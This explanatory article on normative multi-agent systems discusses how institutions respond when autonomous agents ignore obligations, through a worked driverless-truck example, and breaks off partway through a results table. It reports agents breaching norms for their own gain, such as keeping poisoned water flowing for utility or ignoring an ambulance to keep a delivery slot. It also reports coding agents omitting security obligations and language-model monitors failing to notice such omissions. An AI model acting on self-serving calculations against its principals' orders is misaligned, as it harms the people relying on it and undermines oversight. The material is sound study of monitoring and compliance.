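# When an autonomous agent ignores an obligation: penalties, justified refusal, recovery and retry

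## What it means for an agent to ignore an obligation

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that each decide what to do and whose decisions affect one another. They may bid in an auction, share scientific instruments or drive vehicles through the same junction. When different people and companies have built the agents, nobody can inspect or rewrite all of them, so designers often borrow from human societies by setting rules, watching what the agents do and responding to those that break a rule. The field that studies such arrangements is called normative multi-agent systems, and it draws on law, sociology and deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may".

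Some rules require an agent to act, and sometimes the agent does not. It may be cheating, be unable to comply, or have a good reason not to, such as someone's safety. There is no agreement on how the system should respond.

### Norms, institutions and obligations

The field has never settled on one definition of a norm. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider complete agreement impossible because so many disciplines use the word and people use it loosely in everyday speech. They instead take from the philosopher von Wright four parts that norms have in common: who is subject to the norm, what action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether it commands, permits or forbids. Here, a norm means a rule with those four parts. Some norms grow out of mutual expectation, like not bumping into people on the street. Others come from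 an authority, and software mostly issues norms of this second kind.

An institution is the body or software that issues obligations to agents, monitors them and responds to breaches. Institutions vary considerably in how much of this work they do. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh uses the example of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories with no authority over one another share gliders, buoys and data. A member can complain to the organisation that another member has broken a norm, and the organisation can impose a sanction, up to cancelling the offender's membership.

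InstAL is a language for writing institutions as software. In *InstAL*, Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) describe an institution as a program that takes in observed events and keeps a running record of what each agent may do, must do and has the power to do. An agent's act changes this record only if the agent has the power to perform it. An order from an impostor therefore creates no obligation, and ignoring it is not a breach.

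An obligation is a requirement that a named agent do something, under a stated condition and usually by a deadline. Deontic logicians write $O\alpha$ for "it is obligatory to do $\alpha$". *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) stresses that $O\alpha$ does not imply $\alpha$, meaning that an agent may be obliged to act and still not do so.

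### A truck, an ambulance and thirty seconds

In a hypothetical case, a driverless truck is stopped in the left lane at a junction with an ambulance approaching behind it. The junction controller, which is the institution here, orders the truck to clear the lane within 30 seconds. After 30 seconds, the truck has not moved.

The order has five parts, which fit in a tuple:

$$o = \langle a, c, \alpha, d, s \rangle$$

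- $a$ is the agent: the truck.
- $c$ is the condition: the controller has issued the order and the ambulance still needs the lane.
- $\alpha$ is the required action: leave the left lane.
- $d$ is the deadline: 30 seconds, counted from the moment $c$ becomes true.
- $s$ is the consequence of a breach: a fine, say, or a mark on the truck's record.

This tuple closely resembles the one that *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses for planning. That tuple holds an operator (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers the norm, the action that the norm targets, a deadline and a penalty cost. It has no slot for the agent because the model plans for only one agent. The penalty cost is a whole number, the utility that the agent loses by violating the norm. The version above restricts $s$ less, since whether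 a violation should be penalised at all is part of the dispute.

An obligation of this kind passes through a short series of states. Let $t_0$ be the moment when $c$ becomes true. Before $t_0$ the obligation is inactive: the rule about ambulances exists in the controller's software, but the truck owes nothing. At $t_0$ it comes into force. If the truck leaves the lane at any time up to $t_0 + 30$, the obligation is fulfilled, and if the clock runs out with the truck still there, it is breached. It can also end quietly. Should the ambulance turn off into a side street after 12 seconds, the condition no longer holds and there is nothing left to obey. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a norm with a limited context needs terms for its activation and its deactivation, and they count the specification of those contexts among the field's problems. (Whether the truck still owes the move after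 a missed deadline is a further choice, which belongs with recovery.)

InstAL reaches the same result without a clock. It represents time only as the order in which events occur, so an obligation consists of a required event, a deadline event and a violation event that follows if the deadline comes first. A timer at the junction would have to supply the event "thirty seconds have passed". The required event and the deadline can also be conditions on the institution's state. In either case, the violation depends only on which came first, not on the cause. Likewise, "breach" here means only that the obligation applied and the agent did not fulfil it, which leaves open whether the agent is to blame.

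### Making a breach impossible, or responding to it

A system's designer can try to make it impossible for agents to breach their obligations, an approach the literature calls regimentation. Andrighetto and colleagues give the everyday example of a station gate that opens only to a valid ticket. A software example is the electronic institution, a design from a Spanish research institute in which internal programs called governors filter the actions of external agents. The alternative to regimentation is enforcement, which leaves agents free to comply or not and attaches consequences to their choice.

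Gates and filters suit prohibitions because a designer can disable a forbidden action. They don't suit obligations, because there is no comparable way to disable an omission, even though obliging an agent to do $\alpha$ is formally the same as forbidding it not to do $\alpha$. Derakhshan and colleagues observe that an agent with only one action left open to it may still not perform that action. The controller could make the truck move by taking over its steering, but the truck would then be guided only by what the controller can see, and its own sensors would go unused.

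A better reason for leaving breaches possible is that some of them are right. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of British drivers, who must keep to the left. If a landslip blocks that side of the road, it would be absurd to drive into it or wait for someone to clear it rather than pass carefully on the right. They add that norms conflict, that the best choice between them varies with the situation, and that a designer may be unable to settle every such choice in advance. A regimented truck cannot refuse to move, even if a cyclist is in its way, so the question of whether a refusal was justified never arises.

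Enforcement leaves room for bad breaches as well as good ones, and the planning model of Shams and colleagues shows how easily the bad ones can arise. Their software agent helps people respond to an earthquake. It gains 25 units of utility for running a hospital, which needs a supply of water. If it detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution or lose 10 units. Suppose that stopping the water would mean losing the hospital, and that nothing else is at stake. The plan with the highest utility then keeps the poisoned water flowing, because it scores 25 − 10 = 15 and the alternative scores 0. The figures are only illustrative, and a penalty above 25 would reverse the result. But the paper holds that maximising overall utility "justifies the occasional violation of norms", and the institution has no reason to accept a justification based on the agent's own calculation. Designers who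 choose enforcement also need a way to tell a breach like this from the one at the landslip.

The choice need not be the same for every rule. Singh describes his agents as only partially regimented, which seems sensible. Where software can disable an action and nobody can think of a good reason to perform it, blocking it takes less work than running a disciplinary process. Regimentation is poorly suited to orders to act when the machines receiving them can detect things the institution cannot.

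### One missed deadline, four causes

In the truck example, the controller's only information at second 30 is that the left lane is still occupied. At least four different sequences of events could have led to this.

- The order never arrived, because a radio fault lost the message.
- The truck is blocked. It received the order, but a stalled van stands across the only way out of the lane.
- A cyclist is beside it. The truck could move, and refuses because it would hit her.
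- Moving would cost it time. The right lane is slower, and the truck's software ranks its delivery slot above the ambulance.

The truck has an excuse in the cases of the lost message and the stalled van, a justification in the case of the cyclist, and neither in the case of the delivery slot.

No single response suits every case. If the controller fines the truck whenever the deadline passes, the fine is appropriate for the truck that was protecting its delivery slot. It doesn't help with the lost message or the stalled van, because the truck had no choice to reconsider. In the cyclist's case the fine is harmful, because it penalizes the truck for not hitting her. If the controller never fines anyone, the cyclist is safer, but any truck in a hurry can ignore ambulances without penalty.

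Always repeating the order works no better. It may well work after a radio fault, but it cannot work while the van is there. It gives the truck with a delivery slot another 30 seconds' grace. For the truck beside the cyclist, it either achieves nothing or, if the truck's software treats a repeated order as more urgent, pushes the truck towards the one move it should not make. An override, an order from someone with the authority to insist, might get the truck that is merely in a hurry to comply, but it could kill the cyclist if used on the truck beside her.

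A designer can try to shorten the list by making $c$ require that the truck has acknowledged the order. A lost message then never brings the obligation into force, so there is no breach to explain. This is fair to the truck, and Derakhshan and colleagues consider agents' awareness of what norms require an important feature of norms. But the truck with a delivery slot can now easily avoid the obligation by not acknowledging the order, so the uncertainty about the cause moves from the breach to the missing acknowledgement.

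### What happens to the agent, and what happens to the task

In all four stories the ambulance is still waiting, and working out who was to blame does not get it moving. An institution therefore has to decide both what should happen to the agent and what should happen to the unfinished task.

Derakhshan and colleagues separate sanctions meant to deter violations from sanctions meant to ensure that a violation does no harm. The two are easy to confuse because a single sanction sometimes serves both purposes. A heavy fine for tax evasion is meant to cancel the evader's gain. A library fine can instead compensate the library for a book kept too long, and if nobody else wanted the book, the library may even come out ahead. But if a truck ignores an order to make way for an ambulance, money from the truck's owner a week later does not serve the purpose of the order.

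That purpose is a state of affairs, a clear path, while the order names an action. Most norms are like this. The rule against walking on the grass exists to protect the grass, but it is simpler to forbid walking than to make every visitor responsible for the lawn's condition. However, the required action does not always match the purpose. The truck might obey and pull into the very gap that the ambulance was about to use. Or it might stay put beside the cyclist while the controller holds back traffic in the right lane so the ambulance can go through there. The truck would then have breached its obligation but would probably deserve no penalty. If the truck had stayed put to protect its delivery slot, the same detour would serve the ambulance equally well, but it would not settle whether the truck deserved a penalty.

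Singh's account of the ocean project addresses both the task and the agent, though he does not set the two side by side in this way. For the task, he relaxes the usual notion of a correct system to include one that returns to a "good" state after a violation. He addresses the agent in a scenario where a researcher, on her own initiative and in violation of a norm, tells the press about a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay. The sanctioning process absolves her because she broke the norm to protect public health and safety. This is a scenario, not a test, and the paper's description of it does not explain how the process would establish that her reason was genuine.

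### Where the question came from

Probably no single paper came first. The general ideas, that an agent may be right to violate a norm and that a sanction may aim at deterrence or at repair, were published before anyone applied them to simulated cars. Work at the University of Bath contributed most to the traffic version.

Baines and Padget (2015) put software agents in control of simulated vehicles and added institutions to govern them, in *A situational awareness approach to intelligent vehicle agents*, a chapter from a traffic-simulation conference of May 2014. Their slides of the same title go through two scenarios. In the first, a vehicle comes up behind another and flashes its headlights. The British Highway Code gives a flash no meaning beyond "I am here", so the vehicle in front has no clear instruction. When an institution is running, it sends the vehicle in front an obligation to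 change lane, which is very nearly the order to the truck. In the second, a vehicle is between 100 and 300 metres from a red light, and the institution obliges it to slow down for 35 seconds so that it arrives on green. The institution clearly changed the vehicles' speeds in the headlight scenario. In the traffic-light scenario, fuel use changed while journey times stayed similar.

In the slides, vehicles are free to disobey an obligation ("Actors choose whether to meet obligation"), but an actor that does not meet it by the deadline should in general "suffer some sanction". The slides do not specify the sanction. Neither scenario in the slides includes a vehicle that ignores its obligation, and the future work they list instead covers local speed limits in congestion and coordination around a crashed vehicle. Baines's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Challenges in artificial socio-cognitive systems*,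 covers the same ground and gives the institution two jobs: guiding an agent that does not know what to do, and issuing obligations where an agent's pursuit of its own goals would harm the wider population. An agent whose goals conflict with an obligation in this way has a motive to ignore it.

The traffic institutions used InstAL. Padget and colleagues emphasise that, by design, the participants are responsible for detecting and handling violations, while the framework only observes events and keeps the institutional state up to date. If the vehicle in front stays in its lane past the deadline, InstAL can add a violation event to the record, but whoever builds the traffic system has to decide what happens next.

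## Which reasons justify not complying

The truck beside the cyclist and the truck behind the stalled van both miss the deadline, and neither deserves a fine. Designers would want every truck to do what the one beside the cyclist did. In the other case, the sensible response is to tow the van, since nobody wants that delay repeated.

### Justification, excuse and explanation

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between explanations, excuses and justifications that an agent can offer after a breach. An explanation clarifies how the breach came about. An excuse shows that complying was outside the agent's control. A justification gives grounds for not penalising an agent that broke the norm on purpose. The truck that protected its delivery slot can give an accurate explanation (the right lane is slower) and still have no excuse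 or justification.

It is safer to define a justification without mentioning the penalty, as a reason showing that not complying was the right choice in the circumstances. If a justification is defined as whatever earns a waiver of the penalty, the institution cannot use that definition to decide whether to grant one. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, say that the legitimacy of the agent's decision should determine the penalty.

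Philosophers mostly discuss excuses as they apply to people. One definition that van Loon (2023) collects in *The Grounds of Excuses* has the excused person acting wrongly but deserving less blame, or none. The examples that Sliwa (2019) gives in *The Power of Excuses* include tiredness, a wailing infant, duress and ignorance. Few of these carry over to trucks. A list made for software agents fits better, and Boella, Broersen and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, supply one with five classes. The truck examples are added here:

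- **Epistemic:** the agent did not know. The radio lost the order.
- **Power-based:** the agent was unable to comply. A van stood across the exit.
- **Norm-based:** another norm took priority. The truck stayed because a rule against endangering cyclists outranks the order.
- **Counts-as:** the agent interpreted a term differently. The truck moved halfway out and took that to count as clearing the lane.
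- **Social:** everyone does it. No other truck at this junction moves for ambulances either.

The moral philosopher Gert, whom Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues also draw on, has a shorter list: limits on knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. Lack of time matters at a junction, where the truck may not be able to tell within 30 seconds whether the next lane is safe.

Norm-based excuses are justifications, although they are listed as excuses. A truck that stays put because a more important rule forbids moving could have moved, but it claims that staying was the right choice. Boella and colleagues suggest that norm-based excuses keep the trust of other agents better than counts-as excuses do. This is plausible, because others can look up the competing rule, while a counts-as excuse depends on the agent's own reading of a word.

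### Would impartial agents allow it?

Gert also proposed a test for when someone may break a moral rule. A breach is strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues apply the test to invented cases. A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency is strongly justified. So is a robot guide dog when its owner tells it to cross on a green light but it detects a car running the red and moves the other way. A taxi that speeds on an empty road just to arrive sooner is unjustified. They also call it unjustifiable for a household robot with a low battery to charge instead of fetching its owner a third beer.

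None of the cases sorted this way falls into the middle class, where real disputes would arise. For example, the truck might be able to move only by scraping a parked car, or it might estimate a one in a thousand chance of touching the cyclist. Reasonable people would disagree, the breach would be weakly justifiable, and the institution would still have to decide whether to waive the penalty. A truck also cannot consult a panel of impartial agents in 30 seconds, so the test is more useful to designers who write exceptions in advance and to people who review a breach afterwards.

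The word "publicly" matters because everyone can use a permission that everyone knows about. A secret exception for one late delivery might do little damage, but a published exception for all late deliveries would leave ambulances waiting at junctions.

### Reasons drawn from the purpose of the norm

An agent deciding whether to break a norm might consider the value the norm serves, such as safety. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues cite Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in whose account agents justify both compliance and violation by the social and moral values behind a norm.

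Value-based reasoning needs a list of values, a ranking of them and a model of how the agents' combined actions change the situation. The model labels each change as promoting, demoting or not affecting a value. An argument for an action is that it promotes some value. A counterargument defeats that argument only if it rests on a value ranked at least as high.

The British driver who must keep left but finds that side blocked can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. An oncoming car has the same five options, which makes 25 combinations. Keeping left and stopping loses only progress, while keeping left without stopping ends in a collision. Changing lane risks a head-on crash unless the oncoming car gives way, so most drivers would stop and obey the rule when traffic is coming. If the road is clear, changing lane demotes no value, so it is better than stopping or mounting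 the pavement, where there may be pedestrians. An agent can therefore use the method to choose how to break the norm as well as whether to break it.

Whether a reason justifies not complying depends largely on how the agent ranks its values. A driver who ranks personal progress above other people's safety can argue for pulling out into traffic. The remedy is to give agents a ranking that their society accepts, and court decisions or even fables can be evidence of such a ranking. More than one ranking may be acceptable, but it is hard to imagine a society that ranks a punctual delivery above a patient's life, so the truck with the delivery slot has no justification.

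The truck beside the cyclist is a harder case for this method because moving demotes the cyclist's safety and staying demotes the patient's. A ranking of values cannot decide between two people's claims to the same value unless it also ranks the people. A plus or minus sign also does not record that one harm is a near-certain injury and the other a delay of some seconds. The agent can calculate expected values, but it would then be using them instead of the ranking to make the decision.

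Singh and Singh take their evidence from courts in the United States, Canada and England, reasoning that people litigate difficult cases and settle obvious ones informally. They sort the possible reasons for breaking a norm into four groups: promoting the interests of the people the agent represents, promoting those people's values, promoting the public interest, and protesting against the norm. In their public-interest example, which resembles the junction, a driverless car blocks a merging vehicle to keep it from obstructing an ambulance, although the car has no authority to block anyone.

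A reason of the right type is not enough to justify refusal. Singh and Singh adopt three standards from the philosopher Habermas: a claim can be objectively valid (the facts bear it out), subjectively valid (the agent believed it) and practically valid (it was sensible in context). If a car says that it drove on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, we can ask whether a collision was imminent, whether the car believed so, and whether avoiding a minor bump was worth the risk of several head-on crashes. The question about belief matters for the truck, which might stay put to protect its delivery slot and only later find a cyclist in its camera footage. If it then cited the cyclist, the facts would support its claim, but the cyclist was not its reason for refusing.

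In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the dock owner's employee untied it. The Vermont court held that necessity justified tying up, so there was no trespass. Singh and Singh found no suitable cases on speeding to a hospital, probably because police officers let such drivers off. Singh and Singh expect this tolerance to end if the driver harms someone else.

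Singh and Singh argue that an agent sometimes has a duty to break a norm. They start from Thoreau, who held that a person has a duty to break the law if the government requires him to be an agent of injustice towards others. They then limit the duty to foreseeable harm, using the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Railway employees helped a man board a moving train, he dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked a scale onto Mrs Palsgraf. The court did not find the railroad negligent, because its employees could not have foreseen the harm to her. By the same reasoning, an agent has no duty to break a norm if it could not have predicted the harm from following it, or if the link between following it and the harm is too weak. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues summarise the argument somewhat differently, as a duty that arises when following the norm diminishes the value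 that the norm serves.

If the truck obeys by pulling into the gap the ambulance needed, the summary implies that the truck had a duty to disobey, but under the original it had that duty only if it could have predicted the ambulance's path.

The summary doesn't settle whether the truck beside the cyclist has a duty to refuse the order to move. It has no such duty if the order serves the fast passage of ambulances, because moving promotes that value, but it does if the order serves the safety of everyone on the road. Relying on foreseeability avoids this dispute over how to describe the value, because the truck can detect the person it would hit. However, the argument is conceptual, and Singh and Singh acknowledge that its legal sources have a Western, democratic perspective.

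Lawmakers can also write the exception into the rules. *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) describes a Dutch article that forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. The article acts as an implicit exception to more specific traffic rules when following them would be dangerous. If a junction institution attached the same exception to every order, the truck beside the cyclist would have breached nothing. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as danger, and excessive caution is also an offence because the article bans impeding traffic. Police in California stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue by driving at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone, and Prakken thinks this would have violated the Dutch article. A truck that refused to move whenever a cyclist was in sight might violate it too.

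### Which refusals a person may override

Even a good reason for refusing may leave room for someone to insist. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper without experiments, consider machines that refuse commands from their users. The machine checks a command in a fixed order:

1. Is it feasible?
2. Is it safe?
3. Is it acceptable under legal, ethical and social norms?
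4. Is it efficient, given the machine's other responsibilities?

If the command fails a check, the machine refuses and gives its reason. The user can dispute the reason, and the machine then deliberates again. Putting every command through all four checks would be slow, so the machine might run them only after a trigger such as a low battery or an interrupted task.

In the truck example, the order fails the first check because of the stalled van and the second because of the cyclist. An order to cross a solid line would fail the third. The truck considers the delivery slot only at the fourth check, after establishing that it can move safely and lawfully.

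Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues then explain which refusals the user may override. The verdicts below are theirs, and nearly all the examples come from other parts of the same paper.

| Ground for refusing | May the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A risky surgical approach that the surgeon considers necessary |
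| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No | Moving an industrial robot near other workers |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | Driving a taxi off-road when this would damage it |
| Unethical | Yes | Sending phishing emails |
| Antisocial | Yes | Playing loud music at night (an added example) |
| Illegal | Yes | Making an illegal U-turn on an empty street |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Cleaning a spill that is another robot's job |

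A user who overrides a refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the refusal is based on a norm, the user must also understand that overriding it will violate the norm, and argue the point with the machine. A user may not override a refusal based on danger to other people, because they have not consented to the risk. A surgeon may accept a risk to herself, but an operator may not accept one on behalf of nearby workers. The cyclist has not consented either, so the controller could not override the truck's refusal to move.

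The paper is inconsistent about danger to the user. It treats the guide dog as a case where obeying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or someone else, and where the human should have no power to insist. But its table allows an override when the danger is to the user, and here the person in danger is the dog's owner, who gave the command. One way to reconcile the two would be to require that the user knows about the danger. The surgeon has assessed the risk and accepts it, whereas the blind owner does not know that a car is coming and so does not accept the risk by repeating the command. The paper does not make this distinction, and a designer who relied on the table alone would build a dog that steps into the road if its owner repeats the command.

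The phishing example raises a similar problem. The table classifies the refusal as ethical and lets the user override it, although the people who receive the emails, like the workers beside the robot, have not consented. If bystanders are protected because they have not consented, they should be protected from fraud as well as from moving machinery.

### Weighing the options

A truck still needs some way to choose between refusing and obeying. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues adapt one from the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which the agent compares its options two at a time. Each ground for preferring option $a$ to option $b$ has two weights. The justifying weight, $JW(a \parallel b)$, is how strongly the ground supports choosing $a$. The requiring weight, $RW(a \parallel b)$, is how strongly the same ground counts against choosing $b$. The agent adds up the weights of all its grounds, and $a$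 is acceptable against $b$ if

$$JW(a \parallel b) \ge RW(b \parallel a)$$

To pass a comparison with an alternative, option $a$ must have at least as much weight in its favour as against it. An option is acceptable overall if it passes this comparison with every alternative. If several options are acceptable, a separate score ranks them.

Each reason has a justifying weight and a requiring weight because it can support one option without ruling out the other. For example, having to make a delivery slot is a reason to stay in the faster lane, but it does not make moving over wrong. It might have a justifying weight of 2 and a requiring weight of 0.

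Suppose the truck beside the cyclist can move now, wait for her to pass and then move ten seconds after the deadline, or stay in the lane for good. All the weights below are invented.

| Comparison | Ground | JW | RW |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wait over go | The cyclist's safety | 9 | 9 |
| Go over wait | The ambulance gets through ten seconds sooner | 3 | 3 |
| Go over wait | No fine | 1 | 1 |
| Stay over go | The cyclist's safety | 9 | 9 |
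| Stay over go | The delivery slot | 2 | 0 |
| Go over stay | The ambulance gets through | 6 | 6 |
| Go over stay | No fine | 1 | 1 |
| Wait over stay | The ambulance gets through | 6 | 6 |
| Stay over wait | The delivery slot | 2 | 0 |

Waiting is the only option that is acceptable against both alternatives. It is acceptable against going, because the weight for it is 9 and the weight against it is 3 + 1 = 4, and against staying (6 for, 0 against). Going is not acceptable against waiting (4 for, 9 against). Staying is acceptable against going (9 + 2 = 11 for, 7 against) but not against waiting (2 for, 6 against).

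The cyclist justifies missing the deadline, but not blocking the lane after she has gone. An agent that compared only obeying and refusing would have missed this distinction. Without the cyclist, staying would score 2 and going 7, so the delivery slot would not justify staying.

The weights are the weak point, because Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues give no method for setting them, and staying would become acceptable if a truck's software gave the delivery slot a weight of 10. They also count expected penalties among the grounds, which is reasonable for describing how an agent chooses but causes problems for establishing what is justified. If the weight of the fine rises from 1 to 7, the case for going rather than waiting becomes 3 + 7 = 10, against 9 for the cyclist, so going becomes the only acceptable option and the truck hits her. The larger fine changes what the truck does without making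 it right. The fine should therefore be left out when judging whether an action is justified, in keeping with Singh and Singh's view that legitimacy determines the penalty.

### The case for obeying anyway

Everything so far relies heavily on the agent's own judgement, which can be wrong. An autonomous truck may mistake a signpost for a cyclist, or not understand why an order matters. Perhaps it should obey and leave the judgement to whoever gives the orders.

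Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine this mathematically. A person gives orders to a robot that shares her interests but does not know exactly what she cares about. The robot has to infer this from her orders. She values an action by its features, and each feature has a weight that only she knows. She tends to order the better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The gain from letting the robot decide is

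$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

where $R$ is the value of an action to the person and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. A robot that always obeys has $\Delta = 0$.

The first results favour disobedience when the robot's model of the person is correct. The robot then does best by acting on its average estimate of her weights, and $\Delta$ is never negative. This robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational, meaning she always orders the best action. If she makes mistakes, the robot can eventually learn to distinguish them from her preferences, and it does better by not carrying out the mistaken orders.

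The results change when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have and could have a negative $\Delta$, meaning the person would have been better off with plain obedience. Similarly, a truck whose software had no concept of an ambulance would treat the order to leave the lane as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did not cause this harm and made the robots more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

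Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

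This is a good argument against broad discretion, but a weaker one against the truck's refusal. In the model, the person sees the same situation as the robot, and her mistakes are random. The controller's mistake is systematic, because it cannot see the cyclist and will give the same order whenever one is hidden beside a truck. A truck that resolved its doubts by obeying would hit the cyclist. $\Delta$ is also an average, so a policy of always obeying could score well over thousands of orders and still kill someone on the rare occasion when a refusal was needed.

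The best reply to the objection is probably to permit refusal only in narrow cases. An agent that reports a person in its path relies mainly on its sensors, which can fail but which others can test, whereas guessing what people really want relies heavily on the agent's model of them. Designers could allow refusals for foreseeable physical harm to other people and require obedience in most other cases where the agent can comply. This would not help the delivery truck, and neither would the theorems that favour disobedience, because those theorems assume a robot that shares the interests of whoever gives the orders. Researchers have begun to use language models to study how often agents would misjudge even the narrow cases.

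## Detecting a breach and sorting it by type

An institution has to detect that a truck stayed put before it can judge the truck's reason. A camera and a timer are enough to do this at the junction. Most obligations are harder to monitor, and missing actions are generally harder to detect than forbidden ones.

### Why an omission is harder to detect

An ignored obligation is harder to detect than a broken prohibition, because the controller has to show that something did not happen. If trucks may not use the bus lane, one video frame of a truck in that lane proves a breach, whatever happened before or afterwards. To prove that a truck ignored an order to leave the left lane, the controller has to know that the order applied to that truck, when the deadline was, and that the truck did not leave before then.

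Researchers who check business processes against regulations have made the difference precise. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) defines an obligation by a requirement $\pi$, a trigger $\tau$ and a deadline $\delta$, and evaluates it over a trace, which is a sequence of states $L_1, \dots, L_n$. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once. A trace satisfies it if

$$\forall i \text{ with } L_i \models \tau,\ \exists j \ge i:\ L_j \models \pi \ \text{ and } \ \nexists k < j:\ L_k \models \delta$$

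where $L \models \pi$ means that $\pi$ is true in state $L$. In words, whenever the trigger occurs, the requirement must come true before the deadline has passed. The order to the truck is an achievement obligation. A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true in every state while the obligation is in force. According to *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), maintenance obligations often implement prohibitions, and keeping out of the bus lane would be an example.

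A single state can prove that an agent breached a maintenance obligation, but proving a breach of an achievement obligation requires every state from the trigger to the deadline. A gap in the record can therefore hide the first kind of breach or lead to a false finding of the second. Suppose the junction camera fails for four seconds. If a truck cuts through the bus lane during those seconds, its breach goes undetected. If another truck leaves the left lane as instructed during the gap and a similar truck takes its place, a controller that assumes nothing happened while the camera was off will wrongly find the first truck in that lane in breach.

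*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) proposes that a monitor with an incomplete view should judge a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition holds. In its example, robots may not enter occupied offices, so a monitor that cannot tell whether an office is occupied makes no judgement. The monitor also reconstructs actions it did not see, and without this step it would have detected none of the violations in the example. For an obligation to act, the monitor would also have to establish with certainty that the agent had not acted. This would protect the obedient truck, but the controller would miss every real breach that coincided with a camera fault.

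### Language models as monitors

No single sensor can show whether an agent has deleted a temporary password after finishing with it. Developers therefore often have a language model read the record of the agent's work and report any problems, but language models have had particular trouble noticing what is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71% on a score that penalizes both missed items and false reports. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems and code, the three models they tried scored at least 86%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the omission task by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that models struggle with omissions because their attention mechanism, which relates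 parts of a text to one another, cannot focus on text that isn't there.

Those models are now old, but the difference also appears in more recent work on medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models compare notes with transcripts of the consultations, using eight different judge setups. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version in 79 to 94% of pairs, with ties counting as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The judges had no budget for extended reasoning, which may have made them less accurate.

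Rewording the question or taking several votes did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped more. One version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that people do not share the models' particular weakness with omissions.

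An institution that issues its own obligations already has a list of them. The controller can check whether a particular truck left the left lane by a particular second, which is much easier than checking whether anything is missing. Omissions become hard to detect again when an agent's task requires actions that nobody wrote down.

### ObligationBench

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether guard models, which monitor other agents for safety, can find unwritten obligations. It uses "obligation" narrowly, to mean a safety-critical action that an agent was required to perform but did not. In one example, a coding agent added a "remember me" login to a backup management program. It stopped once the functional tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old cookie would still let someone in.

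They first measured how often this happens, using coding tasks with separate tests for function and security. Among the working solutions from the model GLM-5.3, 57% were unsafe because it left an obligation unfulfilled and 30% because it took a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A solution could fall into both categories. Another language model assigned these labels, and the distinction is somewhat unclear, since "failed to add an expiry check" and "wrote an insecure login" can describe the same code. The exact ratio is therefore less reliable than the finding that omissions are common.

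The ObligationBench benchmark contains 240 records of real runs by coding agents. Half have one to five unfulfilled obligations each, 339 in all, such as deleting exposed data or closing an account. The other half are runs of the same tasks with no unfulfilled obligations. GPT-5.6 Sol selected and labelled the candidates, and two experienced software engineers then corrected the labels. Before discussing their disagreements, the engineers agreed on the complete set of obligations in 82% of cases, so the task is not trivial for people either.

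Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing models, 11 general-purpose and three built as guards. They also trained their own, ObligationGuard, by fine-tuning a small model (Qwen3-8B) on 40,000 synthetic runs. They fixed the obligations in advance and had GPT-5.6 Sol write runs that left them unfulfilled. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Model | Reported obligations that were real | Real obligations found | Complete and correct list | Unfinished runs flagged | Finished runs cleared |
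|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 49 | 9 | 93 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 48 | 9 | 91 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90 | 32 | 10 | 63 | 96 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83 | 30 | 7 | 56 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 15 | 1 | 65 | 73 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 40 | 6 | 1 | 29 | 83 |
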